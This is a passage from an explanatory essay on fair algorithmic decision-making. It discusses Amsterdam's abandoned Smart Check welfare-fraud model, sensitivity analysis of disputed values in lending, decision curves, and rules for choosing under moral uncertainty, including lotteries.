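In May 2022, the city tested the first version on about a year of recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

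The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among those who had not. The gap in the city's measure almost disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong. When groups differ in the share of their applications that need investigating, they can't be equal on all four measures in the table unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

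### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in the summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that most of the biases had reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The cut-off was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas the caseworkers flagged only around 7 per cent of people. A higher cut-off would have led to fewer investigations, but it might not have corrected the new bias.

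Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of performance is better supported because it uses outcome counts that the city supplied for each group. The two accounts of bias may be compatible. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, a 22 per cent gap would mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 per cent of the time.

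The project team wanted another 12 months of testing. In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser to the city, recommended ending the project. Later that month the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. On 17 April 2024 the city council agreed. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate, although the city's own analysis had found bias in their choices. The city had already abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation concluded that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

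Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role in the project's development. But the city ran the pilot against the council's advice and stopped it only 20 months after receiving that advice. A larger pilot might have shown whether the model discriminated. But the council objected to profiling every applicant to catch 3 per cent, and that objection would have applied equally to a model with no bias. A policy adviser has since said that the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, told the reporters that the city had still not settled when profiling is justified.

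### Ways to decide despite disagreement

Deliberation helps most when people have misunderstood one another. A group discussion might well have revealed that Cheng and colleagues' participants were answering different questions. Amsterdam has used citizen panels on several AI projects, and IEAI (2025), an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes a participatory process in Amsterdam for finding out what residents value. Discussion can also produce options that nobody had considered. But three meetings did not persuade the Participation Council, and Smart Check's project manager doubted that anything would have. People whose interests or principles conflict may understand one another better after discussion and still want different things, so someone needs the authority to decide.

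Rights can exclude an option however large its benefits. In lending, a ban on using ethnicity removes every policy that breaks it, however profitable, and the lender picks the best of the rest. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, on human rights grounds. However, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains, the judges asked whether the law behind SyRI struck a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. So the court, instead of a designer, set the limit by weighing the two. The court also didn't rule on other systems, and Amsterdam continued to develop Smart Check for more than three years after the ruling.

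An elected body can settle a conflict of principle, and voters can remove it if they dislike the result. But it has to hear about the system in time. Amsterdam's councillors learned of Smart Check in March 2023, after officials had worked on it for years and were about to start the pilot. Elections also don't protect minorities from being outvoted, and welfare recipients are a small minority in Amsterdam. There were about 35,000 of them at the end of 2024, in a population of more than 900,000.

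An appeal can correct a wrong assumption about one person. With λ at 1, a lender that assumes b is 15 will refuse an applicant with a 70 per cent chance of repaying. If she can show that she has savings and would lose only 5, she gets the loan. She can't change λ this way, because it doesn't depend on her circumstances. Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, lost her Dutch welfare benefits in 1984 after a neighbour who worked for the local welfare office secretly watched her home. She went to court and won, but investigators kept broad powers over everyone else. Appeals also do little about needless investigations, which have usually happened before anyone can complain.

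Only a decision not to automate would satisfy people who reject the system itself. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and said agencies should stop using them even before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026). Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds the question difficult. She thinks it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, and would rather address its deeper causes. Without a model, somebody still has to choose whom to investigate. Amsterdam's caseworkers were already weighing needless investigations against missed errors, without writing down how. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

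An agency can also keep the predictions and change what it does with them. Allegheny County has a second model, Hello Baby, which identifies which families with newborns might benefit most from support. *AI Mismatches* notes that this model needs only moderate accuracy to be useful. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistake would then lead to an unnecessary offer of help instead of an unnecessary investigation, although some people might still object to the city searching their data.

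## Finding which decisions depend on the uncertain values

People who disagree about b, the harm of default to the applicant, may still agree about most loans. Sensitivity analysis means varying the uncertain inputs to see which decisions change. It can show how many applicants the dispute over b affects, though not who is right. Some methods require only a range for each disputed value, while others require a complete welfare function or a probability for every possible value.

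### Break-even values

Suppose λ, the weight on the applicant relative to the lender, is 1, and everyone accepts that b is somewhere between 5 and 15. The approval threshold is then between 0.60 and 0.76. The lender should refuse an applicant with a 55 per cent chance of repaying and approve one with a 78 per cent chance, whichever value of b is right. For anyone in between, solving the threshold formula for b gives the break-even value, at which the best decision switches:

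b = (10p − 4) / (1 − p).

| Chance of repayment (p) | Break-even b | Decision when b is between 5 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.3 | Always refuse |
| 0.62 | 5.8 | Approve only if b is below 5.8 |
| 0.72 | 11.4 | Approve only if b is below 11.4 |
| 0.78 | 17.3 | Always approve |

If the repayment chances of 1,000 applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the dispute about b affects the decisions for 160 of them. The other 840 get the same decision whichever of the disputed values is used.

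Break-even values also make the research easier. To decide about the applicant with a 72 per cent chance, a lender needs to know only whether b is above 11.4. A follow-up study that put b between 12 and 14 would settle this case, though it would not fix the exact threshold. The Green Book, the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, calls break-even values "switching values".

### Comparisons without exact weights

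Some policies are worse than others whatever weights people prefer. If b is 5 for borrowers with savings and 15 for those without, the first group does best at a threshold of 0.50, the second at 0.75 and the lender at 0.80. Raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 therefore helps all three, as does lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80. A panel can discard every threshold below 0.50 or above 0.80 without discussing λ. This is the same comparison used to find a Pareto front.

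Pareto comparisons often leave many options. Suppose three lending policies affect homeowners and tenants, two groups of equal size, as follows.

| Policy | Homeowners | Tenants | Worst-off group | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Z | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Switching from any policy to another helps one group and hurts the other, so a Pareto comparison rules out none of them. A generalised Lorenz comparison adds up utilities from the worst off upwards. Y beats Z on both running totals, by 4 to 3 for the worst-off group and by 10 to 9 for both groups together. The economist Anthony Shorrocks proved in 1983 that, when this happens, every welfare function that rises with utility, penalises inequality and treats people alike ranks Y above Z. The comparison doesn't rank X against Y, because Y is better for the worst-off group but X has the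 higher total.

Treating people alike is a substantial assumption. A weighted sum ranks Z above Y if a unit of benefit to tenants counts more than 1.5 times as much as one to homeowners. When stakeholders disagree about which group deserves more weight, an analyst should rely only on the Pareto comparison.

Analysts estimate these utilities from data, so they can also be wrong about which policies to discard. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a method by Viviano and Bradic that keeps only the policies on the Pareto front and then chooses the least unfair of them. The front is estimated from the data, so with a small sample of tenants, chance alone could remove a policy that would have been good for them.

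### Varying inequality aversion

To choose between policies X and Y, an analyst can calculate welfare at different levels of inequality aversion, the parameter α in alpha fairness. At α = 0, welfare is 12 under X and 10 under Y. X's lead shrinks as α rises, and above about 0.7 Y has higher welfare. People who prefer α = 1 and people who prefer α = 3 would both choose Y, so their disagreement about α doesn't affect the decision.

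The switching point depends on where zero utility is set. If the analyst adds 10 to everyone's utility, the switch to Y doesn't happen until α reaches about 2.2. Readers therefore can't interpret a switching point for α unless the report says what zero utility means.

With many policies, the best one can change several times as inequality aversion varies. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of policies in which, at every level of inequality aversion from zero to the Rawlsian extreme, at least one policy reaches a chosen fraction of the best possible welfare. Their algorithm starts near the Rawlsian end and finds the best policy there. It then lowers the inequality aversion until that policy might fall below the chosen fraction, adds the best policy at that point, and repeats the process.

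They tested it on records from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers and can telephone only some of them each week. A single well-chosen policy achieved at least 92 per cent of the best attainable welfare at every level of inequality aversion, and two policies together achieved 98 per cent. In a simulation of aid after a natural disaster, one policy achieved only 71 per cent and two achieved 90. So in the health programme, the choice of α has a fairly small effect on total welfare. But "best attainable" means the best among policies the researchers had already trained, and policies that differ little in total welfare can still differ greatly in who benefits. Three policies for the health programme, for example, had quite different effects on women of different ages and levels of education.

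Such percentages also depend on the zero point of the utility scale. In the example above, Y alone achieves at least 83 per cent of the best welfare at any α. Adding 10 to every utility raises that minimum to 94 per cent without making anyone better off.

### Decision curves

Sometimes the question is whether to use a prediction model at all. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a method for answering it in medicine in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It scores a model by its net benefit:

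net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

For a model that selects men for a prostate biopsy, n is the number of men, the true positives are the selected men who have cancer, and the false positives are the selected men who don't. The threshold t is the lowest risk of cancer at which a man would want a biopsy. It reflects his values, because a man whose threshold is 20 per cent considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

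To draw the curve, the analyst picks a value of t, counts every man whose predicted risk is at least t as selected for biopsy, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this for other values of t. The analyst also draws a curve for giving everyone a biopsy. Giving nobody a biopsy always has a net benefit of zero. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference". A model is worth using if its curve is the highest for all reasonable preferences.

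Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give an example with 740 men, 192 of whom had cancer. The model did better than biopsying everyone when the risk threshold t was above about 10 per cent, and better than biopsying nobody when t was below about 90 per cent. They reasoned that a very cautious man might want a biopsy at a risk of 10 per cent, but that few would wait until the risk was 50 per cent, since that would mean they considered a needless biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. They settled on a range of 10 to 40 per cent, across which the model was best.

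The same method works for loans if a true positive is an approved applicant who repays and a false positive is one who defaults. Suppose a lender with the same 1,000 applicants has an accurate credit model but could have a debt adviser interview everyone instead. The adviser would approve 200 people, and 190 of them would repay.

| Threshold (t) | Value of b at λ = 1 | Credit model | Interviews | Approve everyone |
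|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.25 |
| 0.66 | about 7.6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.47 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| 0.76 | 15 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −1.08 |

A net benefit of 0.20 is as good as 20 repaid loans and no defaults for every 100 applicants. Everyone can rule out approving every applicant. Ignoring the adviser's pay, people who put b below 7.6 should prefer the credit model, and the rest should prefer the interviews.

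*The continuous net benefit* points out that reading one curve for a mixed population assumes that people's thresholds are unrelated to how well the model works for them. In lending, this could easily be false, because borrowers without savings want a high threshold and may also have thin credit records, which could make the model less accurate for them. Separate curves for each group would reveal the problem. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* includes such curves for a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. The model was useful over a narrower and higher range of thresholds for patients who had taken opioids before than for patients as a whole.

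Decision curves are also subject to sampling error, especially when analysts test a model on the data they used to build it. When Vickers, Cronin and colleagues cut their sample to 20 cancers, the average net benefit at a threshold of 60 per cent was 0.065, compared with their best estimate of 0.055 from the full sample. To address this, Vickers (2023) recommends calculating the probability that the model is beneficial and the value of collecting more data.

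### Trying many weights

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis is for people who can't agree on weights or can't state any. It draws a set of weights at random, scores and ranks all the options, and repeats this many times, as Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) explain in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*. The share of draws in which an option takes a given rank is its rank acceptability index for that rank. The average of the weights that put an option first is its central weight vector, which gives the weights a typical supporter of that option would hold.

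For policies X, Y and Z, let w be the weight on homeowners and 1 − w the weight on tenants, with w drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. X comes first when w is above 0.36, which happens in 64 per cent of draws, and Z comes first in the other 36 per cent. A typical supporter of X gives homeowners a weight of 0.68, and a typical supporter of Z gives them 0.18. Y never comes first, but it comes second in 93 per cent of draws.

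Weighted sums can miss a compromise such as Y. An inequality-averse function with equal weights picks Y at any α above 0.7, but a weighted sum always prefers a policy that is excellent for one group. An analyst who discarded Y because no weights put it first would exclude the option that might best settle the dispute. The method also works with other welfare functions, so the analyst can repeat the draws at α = 1 or 2.

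The 64 per cent depends on treating all weights as equally likely, so it is not the probability that X is right. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) makes clear that the method requires some probability distribution over the weights. The choice of groups also affects the result. If the analyst splits the homeowners into those with and without a mortgage, gives both the same utilities as before, and treats every combination of the three weights as equally likely, X's share rises to 87 per cent. Homeowners now have two of the three weights, so on average they get two thirds of the total weight.

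Pelegrina and Pelissari propose giving a randomly drawn weighting more influence when it produces a fairer ranking, for instance one with both groups equally represented in the top ten places. In their experiments with synthetic and real data, this improved the position of protected groups. They accept that the final ranking may put one candidate below another who scores worse on every criterion, and consider this justified for the sake of fairness. But the adjusted shares no longer measure how many weightings support an option, because they include the analyst's preference for equal representation. The unadjusted shares are more informative for a sensitivity analysis, and a report could show both.

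### Inputs that interact

Varying one input at a time can mislead, because the effect of one input may depend on the value of another. When λ rises from 0.5 to 2, the lending threshold falls from 0.65 to 0.56 if b is 5, but only from 0.77 to 0.76 if b is 15. An analyst who fixed b at 15 and varied only λ would conclude that λ hardly matters, while one who fixed b at 5 would find that λ changes the decision for 90 of the 1,000 applicants.

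The choice between X and Y also depends on how group weights and inequality aversion interact. With no inequality aversion, X wins if homeowners have more than 33 per cent of the weight. That threshold rises to 58 per cent at α = 1, 79 per cent at α = 2 and 99 per cent at α = 5. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves more generally that if one allocation is uniquely best for the worst off, any fixed set of positive weights will select it once inequality aversion is strong enough. A panel that has agreed on a very high α may therefore not need to argue about group weights.

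Variance-based analysis, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed, calculates the share of the variation in a result that comes from each input alone and the share that comes from their interaction. If b is 5 or 15 and λ is 0.5 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely, b accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in the threshold, λ for 9 per cent and their interaction for 5 per cent. However, λ matters more to the decision about an applicant with a 60 per cent chance of repaying, who gets the loan only if b is 5 and λ is 2. For that decision, b, λ and their interaction each account for a third of the variation. An analyst should therefore apply the method to decisions as well as to the threshold.

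Probabilistic analysis draws the inputs from their likely distributions and counts how often each decision is best. If every value of b from 5 to 15 is equally likely and λ is 1, the applicant with a 72 per cent chance of repaying gets the loan in 64 per cent of draws. Random draws make sense for b when its spread reflects imperfect measurement, but less sense for λ, because people who disagree about how much applicants should count are not uncertain about a fact. Drawing b at random and reporting the result separately for each λ that somebody defends is clearer. For this applicant, the loan is the better decision in 50 per cent of draws when λ is 0.5 and in 71 per cent when it is 2.

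### Do the exact constants matter?

Gupta and colleagues say that their qualitative results depend on the structure of the utilities and not on the exact constants. The claim is important because nobody elicited the constants from real stakeholders. If the decisions also did not depend on the exact constants, disputes about b would hardly matter.

*First-See-Then-Design* compares rules with a fixed threshold to rules that approve people near the threshold with some probability, to find when randomising improves the trade-off between the lender's utility and fairness. A theorem gives part of the answer. If a lender picks between two rules by lottery, its average utility is the average of the two rules' utilities, weighted by the lottery's odds, and the fairness score is at least as good as the same weighted average of their fairness scores. Lotteries can therefore fill gaps in the Pareto front,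 whatever the constants.

Whether there are any gaps to fill depends on the ratio of the lender's gain from a repaid loan to its loss from a default, and on whether the lender and the applicants benefit from the same outcomes. Gupta and colleagues call these structural properties, but both follow from the constants in the utility tables. In their test on synthetic credit data, randomising brought no improvement when the lender's gain was no larger than its loss. The lender in the running example, which gains 1 and loses 4, meets this condition. The standard constants make the gain about 64 times the loss for the synthetic credit data and 20 times for the hiring data.

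The five datasets also vary the applicants' utilities less than they seem to. In four of them, the harm of a failed loan or hire is exactly half the benefit of a successful one. The table for Home Credit, a set of real loan applications, is the German Credit table multiplied by ten. On a scale where a repaid loan is worth 5, b is 2.5 in all three lending datasets. The fifth dataset, on ventilating patients with sepsis, has a different table.

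Another test gave the two groups in German Credit different utilities, with women benefiting more than men from a loan they repay. Again, randomising enlarged the range of good trade-offs. The standard measure of that range, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.52 when both groups had the same rule and from 0.92 to 0.97 when each had its own. The advantage of randomising can therefore survive one difference between groups, but the test changed only one group's benefit in one dataset. It didn't make default worse for anyone or record whether the same applicants would get loans.

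That omission matters because, in the running example, raising b from 5 to 15 changes the decision for 160 of the 1,000 applicants while leaving the structure the same. At either value, both the lender and the applicant gain from repayment and lose from default, and the lender's loss exceeds its gain. A better test would vary the harm of default in German Credit from 10 to 30, which matches a b of 5 to 15, and count how many applicants' decisions change under the rule that stakeholders had picked.

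### What a report should contain

A sensitivity report should show what was uncertain, who decided how uncertain it was, and who is affected. For the running example, the core of the report could be a short table.

| Input varied | Range | Who chose the range | Decisions that switch, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, with λ at 1 | 5 to 15 | Borrowers with and without savings | 160 |
| λ, with b at 5 | 0.5 to 2 | Borrowers' panel and lender | 90 |
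| λ, with b at 15 | 0.5 to 2 | Borrowers' panel and lender | 11 |
| b and λ together | As above | As above | 207 |

The report also needs to state the scale of the utilities. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that utilities in lending matter only in proportion to one another, and that people should always give them relative to a well-specified baseline. Readers can interpret a range of 5 to 15 for b only if they know that a repaid loan is worth 5 and a refusal is worth 0.

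An overall count can hide which people the uncertainty affects. Suppose 800 of the applicants belong to a majority whose repayment chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 200 belong to a minority whose chances are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. As b goes from 5 to 15, decisions switch for 128 people in the majority and 80 in the minority. The overall rate is 21 per cent, but it is 16 per cent for the majority and 40 per cent for the minority. If places are limited, as with donated organs, the total number of people selected stays the same, so the report should also count the people who gain a place and those who lose one.

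Whoever sets the ranges strongly influences the result. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026), the decision-maker specifies in advance how much extra support a disadvantaged group should legitimately receive, and the analyst varies that number to test the rule. This lets the organisation under scrutiny decide which objections the test will cover. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues likewise justified their range of 10 to 40 per cent with their own arguments instead of asking patients.

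### How a narrow range hides a dispute

A range can be too narrow by accident. Suppose a lender surveys 100 borrowers, and half say that b is 5 and half say 15. The average is 10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 11. If the lender varies b only within that interval, the threshold moves from 0.68 to 0.71 and decisions switch for just 30 of the 1,000 applicants. The lender could call its rule robust, although no borrower gave an answer in that interval. Surveying more people would make the interval even narrower, because it measures uncertainty about the average. To represent a disagreement, an analyst should use the values that people on each side defend.

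Ranges can also be too wide. If someone insists on testing every b from 0 to 50, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90, and half of all decisions appear to be in doubt. A party that wants to block any new rule could use such a range to argue that nobody knows enough to act. Asking for a reason or evidence for each end of the range makes this harder, as does fixing the range before anyone sees the results.

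The width of a range can act as a value judgement. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies welfare functions that rank policies by their worst score over a set of welfare weights. If the weight on homeowners can range from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst scores of X, Y and Z are 5.2, 4.8 and 4.2, so X wins. If it can range from 0.2 to 0.8, the worst scores are 3.6, 4.4 and 3.6, so Y wins. Allowing every possible weight gives the Rawlsian rule. An analyst who judges policies by their worst score and widens the range to be cautious therefore also makes the rule more averse to inequality.

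## Choosing a rule while the values remain uncertain

A lender can use sensitivity analysis to identify the applicants for whom the decision depends on b, the harm of default to the borrower, but it must still approve or refuse each loan. Suppose an applicant has a 72 per cent chance of repaying, and λ, the weight on applicants relative to the lender, is 1. Approving the loan is worth 1.8 to the two parties together if b is 5, and −1.0 if b is 15. Refusing it is worth 0 in both cases.

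### Maximin, regret and expected value

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Approval could be worth −1.0, while refusal is worth 0 whatever b is, so a lender using maximin refuses. Approval is always worth least at the highest b, so this lender treats every applicant as if b were 15, and its threshold is 0.76. The usual objection is that maximin ignores what the lender gives up. If approval were worth 100 when b is 5, the lender would still refuse, to avoid a possible loss of 1.0.

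Minimax regret also counts missed gains, because regret is the shortfall from the best option. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) applies it to imprecisely known utilities. The maximum regret is 1.0 for approving, when b is 15, and 1.8 for refusing, when b is 5, so the lender approves. In this example minimax regret gives the same answers as assuming that b is 10, the middle of the range, with a threshold of 0.70.

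A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the decision even when that option is not chosen. Suppose the lender could also offer debt counselling instead of a loan, worth −0.5 if b is 5 and 1.0 if b is 15. The largest regret is now 2.0 for approval, 1.8 for refusal and 2.3 for counselling. The lender therefore switches from approval to refusal, although the values of those two options have not changed.

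Calculating an expected value requires probabilities. If b is equally likely to be 5 or 15, approval is worth 0.4 on average, so the lender approves. The lender would still approve with any probability below 64 per cent that b is 15, but someone who works with people who have lost their homes might put that probability at 80 per cent. Assuming equal odds is no more neutral than assuming any others.

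| Criterion | Applicant at 0.72 | Threshold | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Refuse | 0.76 | The highest b anyone takes seriously |
| Minimax regret | Approve | 0.70 | Either end of the range, or a new option |
| Expected value at equal odds | Approve | 0.70 | The odds |

Maximin and minimax regret need no probabilities, but they depend on the range of values for b, which people can dispute. Maximin favours approval if the lender lowers the top of the range from 15 to 11, and minimax regret favours refusal if the lender raises it to 18. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) mentions the view that expected value is the right rule when there are definite probabilities and maximin is right when there is no clue what they are. Lenders will usually be between these two cases, with some evidence about b but not enough to settle the probabilities.

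### Paying to find out more

If the lender could learn b before deciding, it would approve when b is 5 and refuse when b is 15. This policy yields 0.9 on average, compared with 0.4 for approving without knowing b, so the information is worth 0.5. MacAskill and colleagues point out that information has value only if it might change what someone does. For an applicant with a 78 per cent chance of repaying, learning b is worth nothing because the lender would make the same decision either way. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using the value of information to decide when to stop asking questions.

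Real surveys are sometimes wrong. One that identifies the right b 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.22 for this applicant, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the lender should approve whatever the result. Two independent surveys of the weaker kind could still be useful together. If both pointed to 15, the chance that b is 15 would be 69 per cent, which is enough for a refusal. Analysts can miss this because they usually judge questions one at a time. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) chooses the question with the best immediate payoff because the best sequence of questions is very difficult to compute.

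Information about b applies to every loan, so its value grows with the number of loans. For the same 1,000 applicants as in the sensitivity analysis, learning b before setting the threshold is worth 60 units, which equals the lender's profit on 60 repaid loans. But the lender has little reason to pay for this information, because it expects to lose 0.4 on the applicant at 0.72 whatever b is, and all the benefit of knowing b goes to applicants. A regulator might have to fund the survey or require it.

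A question that takes little effort to answer can also be too narrow. Asking only whether b is above 11.4 is enough to decide the case of the applicant at 0.72, but not the case of an applicant at 0.75, whose break-even value is 14. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the general point that a limit on regret for one set of policies need not hold for another, whereas an accurate estimate of someone's utilities remains useful when the policies change.

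### When the uncertainty is about what is right

Better evidence can settle b but not λ. Doubt about values such as λ, which philosophers call moral uncertainty, can remain even when someone knows all the relevant facts.

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies their credence (degree of belief) in each moral view by how choiceworthy the option is on that view, then adds up the results. MacAskill and colleagues also apply the value of information to moral questions. In one example, a foundation is about to spend $10 million on malaria nets. It gives a 1 per cent credence to the view that sparing a hen a year in a cage is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. If that view is right, better conditions for hens would do 38 times as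 much good as the nets, so the foundation should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to learn the truth. The credences are invented, and MacAskill and colleagues accept that nobody will become certain about a controversial moral view. The example still shows that a moral doubt can be worth investigating even when the investigation probably won't change the decision.

The calculation requires a common scale for different moral views, and the choice of scale can change the decision. Suppose everyone accepts that b is 5, and an applicant has a 60 per cent chance of repaying. On average, the loan costs the lender 1 and benefits the applicant by 1. The lender gives equal credence to two views. Applicants count half as much as the lender on the first view and twice as much on the second. If the scale gives a unit for the lender the same value on both views, approval is worth −0.5 on the first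 and 1.0 on the second. The average is 0.25, so the lender approves the loan. If the scale instead gives a unit for the applicant the same value on both views, approval is worth −1.0 and 0.5. The average is then −0.25, so the lender refuses.

Rescaling each view so that its best and worst options are equally far apart avoids comparing value across views. But in a choice between two options, only the credences then matter, so the lender follows the view it finds more likely. Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods that avoid such comparisons can also recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory in play.

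Another problem is fanaticism, where an unlikely view determines the decision because its stakes are enormous. Suppose a lender has a 1 per cent credence that lending to someone who then defaults is a grave wrong, worth −1,000. With a 28 per cent chance of default, this lowers the expected value of approval by 2.8, from 0.4 to −2.4.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, argue that the analogy with ordinary uncertainty is weaker because moral theories have no common scale, whereas a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars. Ibo van de Poel, in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, rejects expected choiceworthiness for decisions about imposing risks on other people, partly for the same reason and partly because decisions made that way would be hard to justify. His objection applies more strongly to a welfare agency than to a lender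 whose applicants know the odds and have asked for the loan.

### An imaginary parliament

Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a different approach, in which the decision-maker imagines a parliament where each moral view has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. He called this a metaphor that seemed roughly right, and Newberry and Ord (2021) develop it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives small groups something to trade and large groups a reason to compromise.

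Suppose b is 5, and 60 delegates hold that λ is 0.5 while 40 hold that it is 2, so they prefer thresholds of 0.65 and 0.56 respectively. If they fail to agree, a lottery picks 0.65 with a probability of 60 per cent. With evenly spread repayment chances, both sides would do better under any threshold between about 0.60 and 0.62 than under the lottery. No one has to convert units of utility on one view into units on the other, and delegates can't gain power for their view by declaring that everything is at stake.

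A lottery could still select an option that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes should then win. This deception works only with imaginary delegates. Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, depending on which pair is being decided. Bundling many decisions reduces this problem but makes the bargaining too complicated to work out.

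Compromising by dividing resources also has limits. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, giraffes and canaries are trapped in two flooding mineshafts, and two moral theories differ on which shaft to block. Partly blocking both would kill all the animals, the worst result under both theories. Similarly, granting half of a car loan is no compromise if the borrower can't buy a car with it. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore prefer bargaining about the final outcome to dividing the resources.

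All these methods start from one decision-maker's credences. A lender whose customers disagree about λ has no such credences unless somebody assigns them. Giving one view 60 delegates and the other 40 then means deciding how much each group's opinion should count.

### When a lottery widens the choice

Gupta and colleagues instead use lotteries to reach combinations of profit and fairness that no fixed threshold can achieve. Suppose one rule earns the lender 10 with an unfairness score of 6, another earns 6 with a score of 5, and a third earns 4 with a score of 0. No rule beats another on both profit and fairness. But a lottery that uses the most profitable rule a third of the time and the fairest rule otherwise also earns 6, with an unfairness score of at most 2, so it beats the middle rule. If the middle rule had scored 1, the lottery might not have helped.

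Their main proposition is that lotteries help if and only if the trade-off between fixed rules has such a dent. With an egalitarian planner, they expect dents when the lender gains much more from a success than it loses from a failure. With a Rawlsian planner, the lender's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group. In their proofs, they mostly assert how these imbalances produce dents rather than deriving it.

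The "only if" part is too strong. Suppose two rules are equally profitable, but one puts women ahead of men by 2 on average and the other puts men ahead by 2. There is no dent, because both rules have the same profit and the same unfairness. Yet choosing between them with a fair coin reduces the expected gap to zero. If a single toss sets the rule for everyone, this fairness holds only in expectation, because one group still ends up ahead by 2.

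The tests used a gentler kind of randomising, in which an applicant's chance of approval rises smoothly with the predicted chance of repayment. The researchers tested the rules on German Credit applicants they had not used to select them. Under the egalitarian aim, randomising raised the standard measure of available trade-offs from 0.29 to 0.31 with one rule for everyone, and from 0.63 to 0.96 with separate rules for women and men. Under the Rawlsian aim, randomising made almost no difference.

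A lottery can also hedge against not knowing b. If the lender approves applicants at 0.72 with a probability of 64 per cent, the expected regret is 0.64 whether b is 5 or 15, compared with a maximum of 1.0 for always approving. The lottery doesn't help a lender that uses maximin, and a lender that maximises expected value does better by always approving.

### Is it fair to decide by chance?

The obvious moral objection to a lottery is that it treats identical people differently and gives the loser no reason for being refused. It may also reward persistence, because an applicant with a 64 per cent chance of a loan on each try would have an 87 per cent chance of getting one within two tries. Gupta and colleagues accept that institutions would have to explain and justify randomising, and suggest limiting it to uncertain cases.

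Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness often requires some randomness. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that people can have a claim to a good that doesn't disappear when someone else's claim is slightly stronger. If three patients who need one kidney have claims of strength 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a weighted lottery gives them chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Always choosing the first patient would completely override the other two patients' claims. However, under the lottery the patient with the strongest claim loses half the time.

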